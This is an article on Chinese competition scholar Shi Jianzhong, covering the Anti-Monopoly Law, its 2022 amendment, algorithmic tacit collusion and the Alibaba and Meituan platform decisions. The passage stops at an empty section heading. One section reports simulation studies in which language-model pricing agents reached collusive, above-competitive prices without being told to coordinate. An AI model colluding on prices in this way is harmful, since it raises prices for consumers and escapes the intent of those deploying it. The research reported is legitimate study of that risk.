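# Shi Jianzhong on competition law, algorithms and AI governance in China

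## Shi Jianzhong and China's Anti-Monopoly Law

Shi Jianzhong (时建中) is a Chinese scholar of competition law, the law that stops firms from fixing prices together, shutting out rivals or merging to gain control of a market. He has been a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, in Beijing, since 2003. He was advising the Chinese state on its main competition statute, the Anti-Monopoly Law, before it was enacted. His later writing extends competition law to pricing software, the data that online platforms hold, and legislation on artificial intelligence.

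China University of Political Science and Law's profile *SHI Jianzhong* (2024) lists him as a vice president of the university (since 2015), director of its library (since 2012) and director of its Center for Competition Law. The profile dates from December 2024, so he may no longer hold these offices in late 2026. It also lists him as a member of the expert group that advises the Anti-monopoly Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet. His membership is less certain because the profile gives no dates for it, and MLex's *China's cabinet competition commission appoints 24 experts to advisory group* (2024) described a significant reshuffle that spring in which several influential members left.

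Shi came to competition law from company law. His earliest listed book, from 2000, is about convertible corporate debt. He published a commentary on the new Anti-Monopoly Law in 2008 and a volume on the competition laws of 31 countries in 2009. In 2018 he published an English-language guide to Chinese merger control and was editor-in-chief of two other books, a study of antitrust in the internet industry and a collection of leading enforcement cases. His articles include a 2015 review of the Qualcomm antitrust case and a 2017 defence of the ban on resale price maintenance. In a 2020 article, he proposed using the concept of collective dominance, in which several firms together hold a dominant position, against tacit collusion by algorithms.

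### What the law forbids

Wang Xiaoye (2008), in *《中华人民共和国反垄断法》析评*, an early commentary by another Chinese competition scholar, sorts the statute's substance under four headings.

The first category is monopoly agreements, which are agreements, decisions or other concerted practices between firms that exclude or restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination without a formal agreement, and authorities usually infer it from contact or an exchange of information. In the Shaanxi cement case, for example, producers in one province coordinated their prices. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau's annual enforcement report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2022)*, lists it among the year's major cases.

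The law also forbids abuse of a dominant position, though holding one is lawful. Abuse includes charging unfairly high prices and forced exclusivity, in which a platform demands that merchants not sell on rival platforms (the practice behind the 2021 fine on Alibaba). A claimant therefore has to prove dominance as well as abuse, and dominance can be harder to prove. In 2010 the internet company Tencent stopped the more than 600 million users of its QQ messaging program from running antivirus software from a rival, Qihoo 360, at the same time. Qihoo sued. Liu (2023) recounts in *中國互聯網行業反壟斷監管常態化的挑戰* that the Supreme People's Court had trouble determining dominance and ruled in 2014 that Tencent was not dominant and had not broken the law.

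The law also covers mergers. Firms above certain turnover thresholds must notify the authority before they merge, and the authority can refuse or approve with conditions. In July 2021 it blocked the merger of Huya and Douyu, two game-streaming companies, because the deal would have strengthened Tencent's hold on that market. According to Liu, this was the first ban on a merger between Chinese firms. From 2021 to 2025 the authority closed 3,667 merger reviews, attached conditions to 19 and prohibited only 2, according to Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“十五五”时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026).

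The remaining heading covers restrictions imposed by government bodies, which Chinese lawyers call administrative monopoly. Many foreign competition statutes have no counterpart to it. It applies, for example, when a city makes its hospitals buy only from local suppliers or charges extra fees on goods from the next province. The authority concluded 290 such cases over the same five years, compared with 369 for unlawful agreements, abuses and mergers combined. Shi has worked on administrative monopoly for two decades. His profile lists studies of regional trade barriers for the Ministry of Commerce in 2004 and for the state planning commission in 2016.

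### Twenty years of drafting

In 1987 the State Council's legal bureau formed a joint group with seven departments to write a regulation against monopoly and unfair competition. The effort made little progress for more than a decade. According to Liu, work on the Anti-Monopoly Law sped up only after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the law on 30 August 2007, and it took effect on 1 August 2008 (*Anti-monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2007).

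Shi's documented part begins in that last stretch. The Ministry of Justice supported a comparative study by him of anti-monopoly law in 2003. In 2005 the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office, which prepared bills for the cabinet, supported another, on how other legislatures had built such laws and where those laws were heading. The same office then put him on its expert group for reviewing the draft. China University of Political Science and Law's *Other Research Centers* (2015), which describes the competition law centre that the university founded in March 2007 with Shi as director, adds that he took part in the whole of that revision and review. (The page's English calls the statute the "Law Against Unfair Competition", which is the name of a different Chinese law. The 2008 commentary that it lists is the one on the Anti-Monopoly Law.)

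Shi's role in all of this was advisory. Members of a review group comment on a text that officials draft, and neither university page credits Shi with writing a provision. His profile lists him as deputy head of an expert group on *drafting* a telecommunications law, but mentions only "amendment and review" for the Anti-Monopoly Law. He was also not the only academic adviser. Competition Policy International's *Huang Yong*, a profile of a scholar at another Beijing university, says that Huang advised both the government and the lawmakers throughout the process.

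Shi advised on the law, then criticised it in print within months of its passage. The Chinese title of his article *Highlight Systems in the Antimonopoly Law* (Shi, 2008) refers to the law's highlights "and major shortcomings" (重大不足). Wang also expected problems that year with the law's purposes, its enforcement agencies, its control of administrative monopoly and its relation to sector regulators. The concern about agencies proved justified, as three of them shared enforcement until 2018, when the government merged their antitrust duties into the State Administration for Market Regulation. Its antitrust chief, Wu Zhenguo, explained the merger in The Antitrust Source's *美国律师协会专访中国国家市场监督管理总局反垄断局局长吴振国* (2021).

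### An argument from the text: resale price maintenance

Some of the young law's best-known cases concerned resale price maintenance, in which a supplier dictates the price, or the lowest price, at which its dealers may resell. Ohlhausen (2013), in *Illuminating the Story of China's Anti-monopoly Law*, reports that when officials, lawyers and scholars met in Beijing in 2013 to mark the law's fifth anniversary, they watched a shadow-puppet show that retold the cases on Moutai, a white liquor.

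The dispute was over what an authority or a claimant had to prove. The title of Shi's 2017 article in the journal *Political Science and Law* defends the "legislative appropriateness" of prohibiting the practice in principle and calls for better implementation. The title shows only that conclusion, so the reasoning below is drawn from the statute.

Article 14 of the 2007 law forbade firms to conclude "the following monopoly agreements" with their trading partners, and the first two items listed were fixed resale prices and minimum resale prices. Under this wording, the legislature had already classified both as monopoly agreements. Article 15 exempted a firm that could prove its agreement served a listed purpose, such as technical improvement, and in most cases also that it did not severely restrict competition and that consumers shared the benefit. A ban with an exemption that the firm must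 prove is a prohibition in principle. If the authority first had to show harm to competition, it would carry much of a burden that Article 15 had placed on the firm.

Opponents also relied on the law's text, citing Article 13, which defined monopoly agreements as those that exclude or restrict competition. If that definition applied to Article 14, a resale price clause that did not harm competition would not be a monopoly agreement, even if it appeared on Article 14's list. Economics gives this reading some support. A price floor can protect a dealer who pays for a showroom and trained staff from a discounter who pays for neither, and a brand with many rivals has little power to overcharge. But the definition was in the second paragraph of an article whose first paragraph dealt with agreements between competitors, leaving room to doubt that it covered agreements between suppliers and dealers.

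The 2022 amendment dealt with both points. In its *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国反垄断法》的决定* (2022), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress moved the definition into its own article, Article 16, ahead of the rules on competitors and trading partners. It also added a sentence to the old Article 14, now Article 18, stating that the law does not prohibit a fixed or minimum resale price if the firm can prove that the agreement does not have the effect of excluding or restricting competition.

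Lawyers have described this result with opposite emphasis, even within one law firm. Guantao (观韬中茂, 2022), in a note written with a foreign partner, told clients that resale price maintenance remains prohibited in principle unless the company disproves the anticompetitive effect. Its lawyers Guan and Zhu (2022), in *新反垄断法实施倒计时,企业需要关注什么*, wrote that vertical agreements (those between a supplier and its buyers) are no longer unlawful if they do not restrict competition. Both descriptions fit the law's wording, but the burden of proof decides most disputes. It remains on the company, as defenders of the ban wanted, so the company loses when the evidence is thin. Opponents of the ban won recognition that effects matter, so a company no longer needs to show a benefit if it can show that the agreement does no harm.

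The concession is also narrower than its public presentation. The law's text limits the new defence to the two resale-price items, but Wang Xiang, an official of the legislature's legal affairs commission, described it to the state news agency as covering vertical agreements generally, according to Zhao (2022), in *我国反垄断法完成修改保护公平竞争*. A separate safe harbour does cover vertical agreements generally, for firms that can prove a market share below a level set by the authority and meet its other conditions.

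### The 2022 amendment and the digital economy

The amendment took about four years. The State Council's Anti-monopoly Committee put it on its work plan in 2018, according to *新《反垄断法》解析系列文章之七* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun. The reason for the amendment most relevant to Shi's later work was the growth of the internet industry. The 2007 law had no provision specific to that industry, and Liu notes that by the end of October 2020 the mainland authorities had not publicly penalised any Chinese internet company under it.

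An early draft, from January 2020, listed network effects, economies of scale, lock-in and the ability to control data as factors for authorities to consider when assessing dominance online. In *Antitrust Regulation in the Digital Economy*, Zhang (2020), who teaches at Tsinghua University, urged restraint. Zhang saw the Anti-Monopoly Law as a last resort and thought most disputes between platforms, merchants and consumers should first be handled under contract, consumer and e-commerce law. The final statute left out the draft's factors but kept a clause about means.

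The rule on data and algorithms changed between the draft and the final law. *千呼万唤始出来* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the October 2021 draft, under which firms must not abuse data and algorithms, technology, capital advantages or platform rules to exclude or restrict competition. Read alone, that wording creates a free-standing offence. Article 9 of the law as passed on 24 June 2022 instead bars firms from using those means to engage in monopolistic conduct "prohibited by this law". An authority that relies on Article 9 therefore still has to find a monopoly agreement, an abuse of dominance or an unlawful merger under the rest of the statute. The article makes clear that using software to do any of these is no excuse, but it adds no new kind of violation. Article 22 repeats the rule for dominant firms, again by reference to abuses that it already lists.

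So if two firms' pricing algorithms settle on high prices without any agreement or contact between the firms, Article 9 prohibits this only if another article does.

Article 19, also new, may reach further in practice. It forbids a firm from organising a monopoly agreement among other firms or giving them substantial help in reaching one. A platform or software supplier can now be held liable when competing customers reach such an agreement through it, even if it does not compete with them. According to Hunan Daily (湖南日报, 2022), the maximum fine for an agreement that the firms never carried out rose from 500,000 yuan to 3 million. Managers personally responsible for an agreement can be fined up to 1 million yuan, a penalty the old law did not include. For an unlawful merger that harms or may harm competition, the maximum fine rose from 500,000 yuan to 10% of the previous year's sales. The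 authority can also examine deals below the notification thresholds, a power aimed at large firms that buy small rivals early.

Two additions concern government. Article 5 writes fair competition review into the statute, requiring public bodies to check their own rules for harm to competition when they make them. Shi had studied how to make this review work in a 2019 project for the State Administration for Market Regulation. This shared subject is the closest documented link between his research and a provision of the amendment, but it does not show that the provision came from him. Article 11 commits the state to strengthening its antitrust staff. Liu estimated that the central authority would still have no more than 80 enforcement officials at the end of 2023, about a fifth of the staff of Germany's cartel office.

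Shi's comment on the new law, published in September 2022 in a newspaper of the Party's discipline inspectors, is about capital. In the passage that Liu quotes, which does not discuss algorithms, he warns that the disorderly expansion of capital can make related industries too concentrated and leave them under the control of the same investors, which may restrict competition and suppress innovation. He calls healthy interaction between competition and innovation a necessary condition of high-quality growth. The government had been campaigning against the "disorderly expansion of capital" since December 2020, and Shi's wording closely follows the official language of the time. His warning also has legal content, because it gives a reason for Article 9 to name capital alongside data and algorithms, and it points towards merger control, where common ownership across an industry comes to light.

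The authority has not yet filled in that part. Legal Daily reported that at a briefing on 2 December 2026, one of its officials promised action against platforms that use "data and algorithms, technology, capital advantages and platform rules" to monopolise, repeating Article 9 nearly word for word. Another official listed algorithmic collusion among the practices that need more research.

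## Collusion by pricing algorithms

Shi's 2020 article in the journal *China Legal Science*, 共同市场支配地位制度拓展适用于算法默示共谋研究, proposes extending collective dominance to algorithmic tacit collusion, a case that Article 9 leaves open. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high by watching and responding to each other, without agreeing or communicating. If the law treated such firms as jointly dominant, the rules on abuse would apply to all of them.

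Jiao Haitao and Song Tingting (2021), in *数字时代共同市场支配地位的认定标准*, credit Shi's article with the argument that algorithms change the market conditions that affect the risk of collusion, making the elements of collective dominance much easier to satisfy. Jiao is a professor at Shi's university, and Song was then a master's student there. They share Shi's interest in collective dominance but think the Chinese test for it is too crude. Shi's documented contribution is the proposal and this argument. The other steps below come from the statute, economics and other scholars.

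### Why fast reactions keep prices high

Suppose two sellers of the same product each earn 50 yuan a day while both keep the price high. If one slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 100 yuan a day until its rival reacts. A price war then cuts its earnings to zero. Let d be the daily discount factor (what one yuan due tomorrow is worth today) and k the number of days before the rival reacts.

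Keeping the price high forever is worth 50/(1 − d), while undercutting is worth 100(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). A seller therefore gains nothing by undercutting if 50 ≥ 100(1 − d^k), that is, if d^k ≥ 1/2.

With d at 0.99, keeping the price high is worth 5,000. If the rival takes 90 days to notice and respond, d^k is about 0.40 and undercutting is worth about 5,950, so high prices can't be sustained. They can be sustained if the rival's software responds within a day, because d^k is then 0.99 and undercutting is worth only 100. Undercutting becomes more profitable than keeping the price high once the lag reaches 69 days.

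The result depends heavily on the daily discount factor of 0.99. Interest alone would not justify a factor this low. At 5% a year, undercutting would be profitable only if the rival took more than 14 years to react. A factor of 0.99 makes sense if there is also about a 1% chance each day that the high prices end anyway, because a new seller arrives or the product goes out of date. By this arithmetic, software makes the most difference in markets that change quickly, since two patient sellers in a very stable market could keep prices high without it.

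Xu Lei (2025), in *算法合谋、“协议”界定与司法实践*, a brief by an economist at Liaoning University, describes how software shortens the lag between a price cut and rivals' response. It monitors rivals' prices automatically and on a large scale, so a cut is hard to hide, and it responds fast enough to remove most of the profit from the cut. Xu adds that competitors may hand their pricing to the same outside company, such as a cloud provider, which can then coordinate them.

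The arithmetic leaves out how the sellers reach a high price. Low prices can be just as stable, and sellers who cannot communicate might never manage to raise them.

### Whether software gets there unprompted

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an influential experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues that tested whether language models collude when setting prices. In a simulated market with two firms, a separate language model agent sets each firm's prices over many rounds. The agents do not see the demand function and can communicate only through their prices. The firm with the lower price sells more, but some buyers stay with the other. The researchers first tested candidate models as monopolists, since a model that cannot price well without a competitor reveals little in a duopoly, and chose GPT-4 (now long superseded).

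They measured prices and profits mainly over the last 50 rounds and compared them with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would charge. For example, in a common setting of this type of demand model, with a unit cost of 1, a product quality of 2, an outside option worth 0 and a differentiation parameter of 0.25, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each firm earns about 50% more at the monopoly price.

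According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to coordinate. Their written plans showed concern about price wars. The result also depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompts. One prompt told the agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability, while another mentioned exploration, aggressive pricing and the extra sales that a lower price can bring.

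*How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026) includes a tougher test, in markets for identical goods where the cheapest seller takes every customer, as in the invented example above. Standard learning algorithms usually end up at the competitive price in these markets. Agents built on the Fish design could keep prices above it, but another way of deploying language models tended towards the competitive range when matched against a copy of itself. The base model and the prompt did not determine the outcome by themselves.

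These are simulated markets with few sellers, so they cannot show how common the effect is in real shops. They do show that a firm can give its software an ordinary instruction to make money and end up with collusive prices, and that the firm's choices about deployment affect the result. This matters when a court decides whether to hold the firm responsible.

### The trouble with the ban on monopoly agreements

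The ban on monopoly agreements clearly covers some algorithmic pricing, such as when firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. Yang (2025), in *The Algorithmic Collusion Dilemma in the Framework of Anti-Monopoly Law*, gives the example of the 2015 Topkins case, in which the US Department of Justice prosecuted algorithmic price fixing by sellers on Amazon.

Competitors can also coordinate through a shared platform. In a US case against Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, the court reasoned that a driver who accepts Uber's pricing algorithm knows that the other drivers will accept it too. *Brief Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust in China*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests that the same facts may amount to a monopoly agreement under Chinese law. Since 2022, Article 19 has also allowed the authority to pursue the platform itself.

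Collusion becomes hard to prove when each firm uses its own software. One program may follow published prices, while another may learn by trial and error that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. The firms exchange no messages that investigators could find. Jiao and Song explain why the concept of a concerted practice does not easily solve this problem. Authorities already rely on circumstantial evidence to prove such a practice, and when software is involved they must also connect the firm to the algorithm and the algorithm to the coordinated price. They must also show some meeting of minds.

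Under the 2021 platform economy guidelines of the State Council's Anti-monopoly Committee, a concerted practice can arise through data, algorithms or platform rules. But the guidelines expressly exclude parallel conduct, such as following a rival's price, when each firm decides independently. Tacit collusion between separately owned algorithms looks very much like this excluded conduct.

### Treating several firms as one

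Collective dominance can be established without evidence that the firms communicated. The concept comes from EU law, whose ban on abuse of dominance applies to "one or more undertakings". In the Compagnie Maritime Belge case of 2000, the EU's Court of Justice held that separate firms can hold a dominant position together if they act on the market as a collective entity. Proof of an agreement can help to show this but is not essential, because other connecting factors, including the structure of the market, may be enough. An abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Intellectual Property and Competition Law* gives the lower demands on evidence as an advantage of using the concept against algorithmic tacit collusion.

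China's statute does not contain the term. Its nearest provision is a presumption based on market share, which was Article 19 when Shi wrote and has been Article 24 since 2022. The law presumes dominance when one firm has half of the market, when two firms together have two thirds, or when three together have three quarters. The presumption does not cover any firm with less than a tenth. A firm can rebut the presumption with evidence that it is not dominant.

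Suppose that three sellers hold 40, 25 and 15 percent of a market. The law presumes that all three are dominant, because together they hold 80 percent, which is above the three-quarters threshold, and each has at least a tenth. The largest seller alone falls short of the one-half threshold for a single firm, and the two largest, with 65 percent, fall just short of the two-thirds threshold for a pair. The authority can apply this presumption without evidence about the sellers' software or about whether they compete.

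### Jiao and Song's objection

Jiao and Song think the Chinese presumption of joint dominance goes wrong because three firms with 80 percent of a market may be competing hard for each other's customers. They also give the example of a market in which three firms hold 55, 15 and 15 percent. The presumption makes the largest firm dominant alone, jointly dominant with either of the others, and jointly dominant with both, even though the smaller firms do not control the price if the largest one does.

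The one-tenth rule is also a problem. Collectively dominant firms share a single position, so it makes little sense to exclude one of them and still presume that the position exists. If three firms had market shares of 42, 24 and 9 percent (again invented), their combined share would be exactly three quarters, enough to meet the test for three firms. The smallest would then be excluded because its share is below one tenth. The law would still presume that the other two were dominant, although their combined 66 percent would have failed the test for two firms.

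The authorities have relied on this presumption in two drug-ingredient cases, neither of which depended on pricing software. In the first, from 2017, nine Chinese firms had the certification required to produce isoniazid, but only three produced it. Two of the three together held at least 77.14 percent of the market throughout 2013 to 2016, and the authority found them dominant without examining the links between them. In a 2018 case on the ingredient for chlorpheniramine, an allergy drug, the authority went further, noting that the only two producers had signed a strategic cooperation agreement, that one was a possible buyer of the other, and that they had coordinated their conduct. Jiao and Song consider this close to a proper analysis, though the authority did not explain how the factors related to each other.

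In place of the market-share shortcut they propose four elements:

- a market environment or economic links that make lasting parallel conduct possible;
- conduct so consistent that the firms appear to outsiders as one entity;
- a shared awareness that the conduct restricts competition;
- no effective check from competitors, trading partners or consumers.

Jiao and Song's test partly helps Shi's proposal, because price-tracking software can supply the transparent environment the test requires, even in a market that is not concentrated. They regard such a market as the more likely setting for collective dominance in the digital economy. But the statutory presumption of dominance stops at three firms, so it would not cover twenty small sellers whose programs match each other's prices. The authority would have to prove the sellers' dominance from the general factors. The last element of the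 test would often fail, because outsiders can usually undercut a high price in a crowded market with easy entry.

The awareness element brings back some of the difficulty that collective dominance was supposed to remove. Jiao and Song would infer awareness from a working system of monitoring and punishment, since firms that punish a price cut presumably know what they are protecting. This inference works for a manager who sets software to retaliate, but less well for one who told an agent to maximise profit and never looked at how it did so. Fast price matching alone cannot establish awareness, because a fiercely competitive shop would also match prices quickly.

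### What counts as the abuse

Even a proven joint dominant position is lawful until the firms abuse it. The statute's list of abuses does not include charging the same price as a rival. The closest item is selling at an unfairly high price, which takes more than a high price to prove.

Under the regulator's rules on abuse, officials should compare the price with what other sellers charge in similar conditions and what the same seller charges elsewhere, and check whether it has risen much faster than costs. A comparison within the market is useless if every seller's software has settled on the same price, so costs are a better guide. If a product costs 40 to supply throughout and its price climbs from 50 to 60, costs do not explain the rise, but stronger demand might. No Chinese rule fixes the margin at which a price becomes unfair. According to the Max Planck Institute abstract, research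 on collective dominance has focused more on how to establish dominance than on how to identify its abuse.

Then the authority has to decide what to order. It cannot sensibly tell a seller to ignore its rivals' prices, because competition depends on sellers watching them. It could cap the price, which would make it a price regulator, or restrict the software, for instance by making it wait before matching a price cut. In the two-seller example, a delay of 69 days would be enough to make undercutting profitable again. But the same delay would also keep an honest competitor from passing on a lower price, which could hurt customers.

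Because of these serious drawbacks, the proposal is most convincing for markets with a few large sellers, stable costs and little entry. In such a market, the authority could show joint control and measure the rise in price. For most other uses of pricing software, relying on collective dominance means the authority doesn't have to find evidence of communication between the firms, but it must then prove excessive pricing, which is hard even against a single firm.

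### Widening "concerted practice" instead

Other Chinese scholars would rather broaden the rules on monopoly agreements. *算法时代垄断协同行为认定理论的完善*, an article in Beihang University's social science journal, proposes interpreting "information exchange" more broadly. The law would presume an exchange whenever a firm knows or can foresee its competitors' relevant information, unless the firm proves otherwise. Firms would also have a stronger duty to distance themselves publicly from coordination.

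This approach has a large advantage over Shi's because the authority would not have to prove dominance or an unfair price. But taken literally, the presumption would apply to nearly every online seller, since anyone who reads a rival's website knows its prices. The article's more useful suggestion is to look for human choices in how an algorithm is designed and run, especially settings that artificially make the market more transparent or the sellers' programs more alike. For example, an authority can identify and forbid a manager's decision to publish future prices in a format that only competitors' software can read. Where there is no such choice, the authority would again lack evidence.

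*寡头市场协同行为的反垄断法应对* (2024) proposes applying the rules on monopoly agreements first and using collective dominance as a supplement. If firms in a concentrated market behave alike, the authority could infer a concerted practice from some degree of communication, the market conditions and the lack of a reasonable explanation. This ordering seems sound because evidence of contact makes a case simpler, and the authority can keep collective dominance for concentrated markets where it finds no such evidence.

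Zhao Xiaomeng (2024), in *算法默示合谋反垄断规制理念的反思与回正*, rejects any widening of the law. Zhao sees tacit collusion as a middle state between acting alone and making an agreement. Zhao considers its outcome legally neutral and thinks the authority should step in only if it finds some additional factor. Zhao also argues that algorithms improve the technical conditions for an old mechanism and do not necessarily create a new harm. The two-seller arithmetic supports Zhao's point about the mechanism, which is the same whether the lag is one day or ninety. It gives less support to leaving the law alone, since a shorter lag lets high prices survive in markets where they would have collapsed with a longer one.

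American scholars have a similar dispute. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that the assumptions that justify tolerating ordinary tacit collusion do not hold for algorithms, and that existing US antitrust law can be applied to tacit collusion by algorithms. US law has no doctrine of collective dominance, so Sethi has to rely on the law on agreements.

China University of Political Science and Law's list of Shi's selected publications includes no reply to these objections. The latest article on the list is the 2020 one on collective dominance.

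### Where the rules stand

The legislature did not take up the proposal when it amended the law in 2022. The January 2020 draft left the provision on joint market shares unchanged, as Jiao and Song point out, and the final law kept the same thresholds. The regulator's interim rules on abuse went somewhat further. They require officials assessing the dominance of two or more firms to consider market structure, transparency, how similar the products are and how consistently the firms behave. Those factors apply fairly well to pricing software, but the rules do not rank or weight them.

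The State Administration for Market Regulation still treats algorithmic collusion as a subject for study. At the December 2026 briefing, Wang Shizhong, who heads its competition coordination department, grouped it with platforms' demands for the lowest price on the internet and "killer acquisitions" of small rivals, according to Legal Daily. Wang also promised further work on the Anti-Monopoly Law and its supporting rules, and new or revised guidelines for the platform economy, during the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

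The authority's enforcement plans for the same period are more definite. It intends to punish price fixing and unfairly high prices, and to explore using large AI models to monitor important industries. This could help it spot parallel prices, but it would still need either evidence of coordination or a case for joint dominance and abuse. Wang did not say which it would pursue against self-learning software.

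## Platform cases and the legal concept of data

The State Administration for Market Regulation has been much more confident in acting against large platforms than against pricing software. Its leading case is the decision of 10 April 2021 against Alibaba, which had forced merchants to sell exclusively on its platform since 2015. China's digital economy was booming during this period, growing from 27% of GDP in 2015 to 41.5% in 2022, according to Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*.

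### The Alibaba decision

The authority began by defining the market, since a market share depends on what is counted. *182亿反垄断处罚决定抢先看* (Xie Shipo, 2021), a note from the law firm Han Kun, describes how the authority settled on online retail platform services in mainland China. A platform serves both merchants and shoppers, and each group comes for the other, so the authority considered what each could use instead. For merchants, it looked at the area and hours a shop can cover, its costs, its chances of finding buyers and how fast it learns what they want. For shoppers, it looked at factors including the range of goods. It concluded that physical shops were too different to belong to the same market.

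This step did much to decide the case. If a quarter of all retail sales took place online, a platform with 60% of online sales would have only 15% of all retail sales and would be hard to call dominant.

In the narrower market, Alibaba passed the one-half threshold for presuming dominance. According to the authority's figures for 2015 to 2019, reported in TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021), it had more than 70% of the combined revenue of the ten largest platforms and more than 60% of online retail sales. Officials could also use the Anti-monopoly Committee's platform guidelines, issued that February. Under these guidelines, they are to consider network effects, users' switching costs and how hard it is for a newcomer to obtain data (Kawashima, *中国におけるデジタルプラットフォーム事業者の規制強化*, 2022).

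The abuse was easier to establish. Article 17 of the 2007 law forbade a dominant firm to make its trading partners deal only with it, unless it had a valid reason. Alibaba had told merchants not to open shops on competing platforms or join those platforms' sales promotions, and it enforced these demands with rewards and punishments. Under the guidelines, officials can generally find a violation if a platform punishes a merchant, for instance by pushing its goods down the search results or keeping its deposit. Rewards such as subsidies and extra traffic may benefit merchants and shoppers, so they are a violation only if they clearly exclude or restrict competition.

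The harm to competition comes from how merchants respond when forced to choose between platforms. A merchant that makes 60% of its sales on the largest platform and 20% on each of two smaller ones will stay on the largest, even if the smaller ones charge lower fees. Each merchant that does so leaves the smaller platforms with fewer goods and therefore fewer shoppers, giving the next merchant more reason to do the same. In a signed commentary on the decision, published by the Shanghai news site Kankanews, Shi argues that the practice stifled competition between platforms, between brands and among sellers of the same brand. Weaker competition among suppliers then reduces the incentive to innovate, and consumers ultimately lose.

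Li Lingfang and colleagues (2026), in *平台经济反垄断监管*, a review of research on platform competition, report two arguments that some economists make for exclusivity. A platform may spend more on promotions such as shopping festivals if it expects its merchants to stay. Exclusivity also stops rivals from profiting for free from a merchant that the platform has made well known. Both arguments would be more persuasive coming from a new platform than from one that already had most of the market and punished merchants who refused exclusivity.

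Alibaba's fine was based on its 2019 domestic sales of 455.712 billion yuan, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, a translation of the decision. The fine was 4% of those sales, or 18.228 billion yuan, about three times the previous record of 6.088 billion, which Qualcomm had to pay in 2015. The law allowed a fine of 1% to 10%, or roughly 4.6 to 45.6 billion yuan. The authority published a guidance letter with the fine, which was a first according to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine*, and Alibaba had to confirm its compliance for three years.

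Shi calls the 4% penalty fairly moderate. He thinks it reflects the reach and duration of the conduct, as well as the state's wish to support platforms. In *Alibaba strikes confident tone after record USD 2.8 billion anti-monopoly penalty*, Song Jingli reports that Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 9% on the next trading day and that analysts considered the penalty rather small. Investors' relief that the case was over may explain part of the rise.

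Shi also praises the decision's legal and economic analysis as thoroughly researched, but nobody tested it. Alibaba waived its rights to comment, mount a defence and have a hearing, and the decision came four days after the authority presented its objections, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Verfassungsblog's *Alibaba* (2021) reports that the whole case took four months, when nine to twelve is normal. The reasoning may well be right, but later defendants would know more about its strength if Alibaba had disputed the market definition.

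In October 2021 the authority fined the food delivery platform Meituan for the same practice. According to Kawashima, the fine was about 3.442 billion yuan, or 3% of Meituan's domestic sales in 2020. Meituan also had to refund the deposits it had taken from merchants under exclusive deals.

### How strictly to regulate platforms

In the Alibaba commentary, Shi argues that the Anti-Monopoly Law should apply to platforms as it does to everyone else, and that officials should use it with care. He thinks a new industry needs an observation period because early or excessive enforcement can damage innovation. He writes that after more than twenty years, China's platforms had grown from children into youths. Their business models had largely settled, so officials could clearly identify the harm done by forced exclusivity, by platforms that favour their own products and by acquisitions meant to eliminate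 small rivals. He wants enforcement to stay within the existing statute and leave room for another Alibaba to emerge.

Kawashima explains the timing differently, arguing that a scandal in April 2020 is a likelier trigger for the crackdown than the speech that October in which Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators. In April, the social network Weibo, whose largest shareholder was Alibaba, hid posts about an Alibaba executive's affair. Party officials took this as a sign that platforms were encroaching on the Party's control of public opinion, and resistance to antitrust enforcement weakened. Many people date the crackdown from Ma's speech, but the draft platform guidelines came out about two weeks after it, and Kawashima thinks they were too detailed to have been written so quickly. Kawashima's account rests partly on inference, and Kawashima adds that a political trigger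 does not prove that politics shaped the individual decisions. But the account fits the dates better than Shi's, since forced exclusivity was as easy to recognise in 2018 as in 2021.

The delay is also the best argument for imposing duties in advance. Alibaba's practice ran for more than five years before the fine, and a fine of 18 billion yuan does not give rivals back the merchants they lost in the meantime. Li and colleagues describe the alternative that the EU adopted in 2022, the Digital Markets Act. It designates certain very large platforms as "gatekeepers" and gives each a list of obligations, such as not misusing the user data it collects and not blocking merchants from dealing directly with customers. Officials do not have to prove harm in each case. In the United States, a school of scholars named after Justice Louis Brandeis has called for similar advance regulation, arguing that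 antitrust law's focus on consumers overlooks harm to other businesses.

Treating platforms as public utilities would go further. Railways and electricity grids typically have to serve all customers on non-discriminatory terms, often at prices a regulator approves. A shopping platform regulated this way could not demand exclusivity at all, but the regulator would have to set or review its commissions, which becomes harder as the service changes.

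The research that Li and colleagues survey gives reasons for caution about general bans. In one model, banning a platform from selling its own products alongside its merchants' can reduce welfare, because shoppers lose the platform's better products. In several others, making rival services work together weakens price competition between them. Zhang, who sees antitrust as a last resort, is similarly cautious. But the economic findings count against some advance duties far more than others. None of them supports letting a dominant platform punish merchants for selling elsewhere, so a narrow advance ban on that conduct would carry little risk.

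China has continued to enforce the law case by case and has raised the penalties. In July 2026, *查处携程垄断案释放反垄断反内卷强烈信号* (People's Daily, 2026) described the decision against Ctrip, an online travel agency, as the first on a new type of monopolistic conduct. It was also the first platform case to combine three kinds of penalty, and its fine was the highest of any platform case so far as a percentage of sales, above Alibaba's 4%. The statute provides for an order to stop, confiscation of unlawful gains and a fine for abuse of dominance. Confiscation matters for deterrence because a fine tied to sales can be smaller than the profit from the abuse.

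The newspaper's headline calls the case a signal against monopoly and "involution" (内卷), the official term for self-defeating competition such as endless price wars. Those aims can conflict, because competition law usually protects price cuts.

### What Shi means by data

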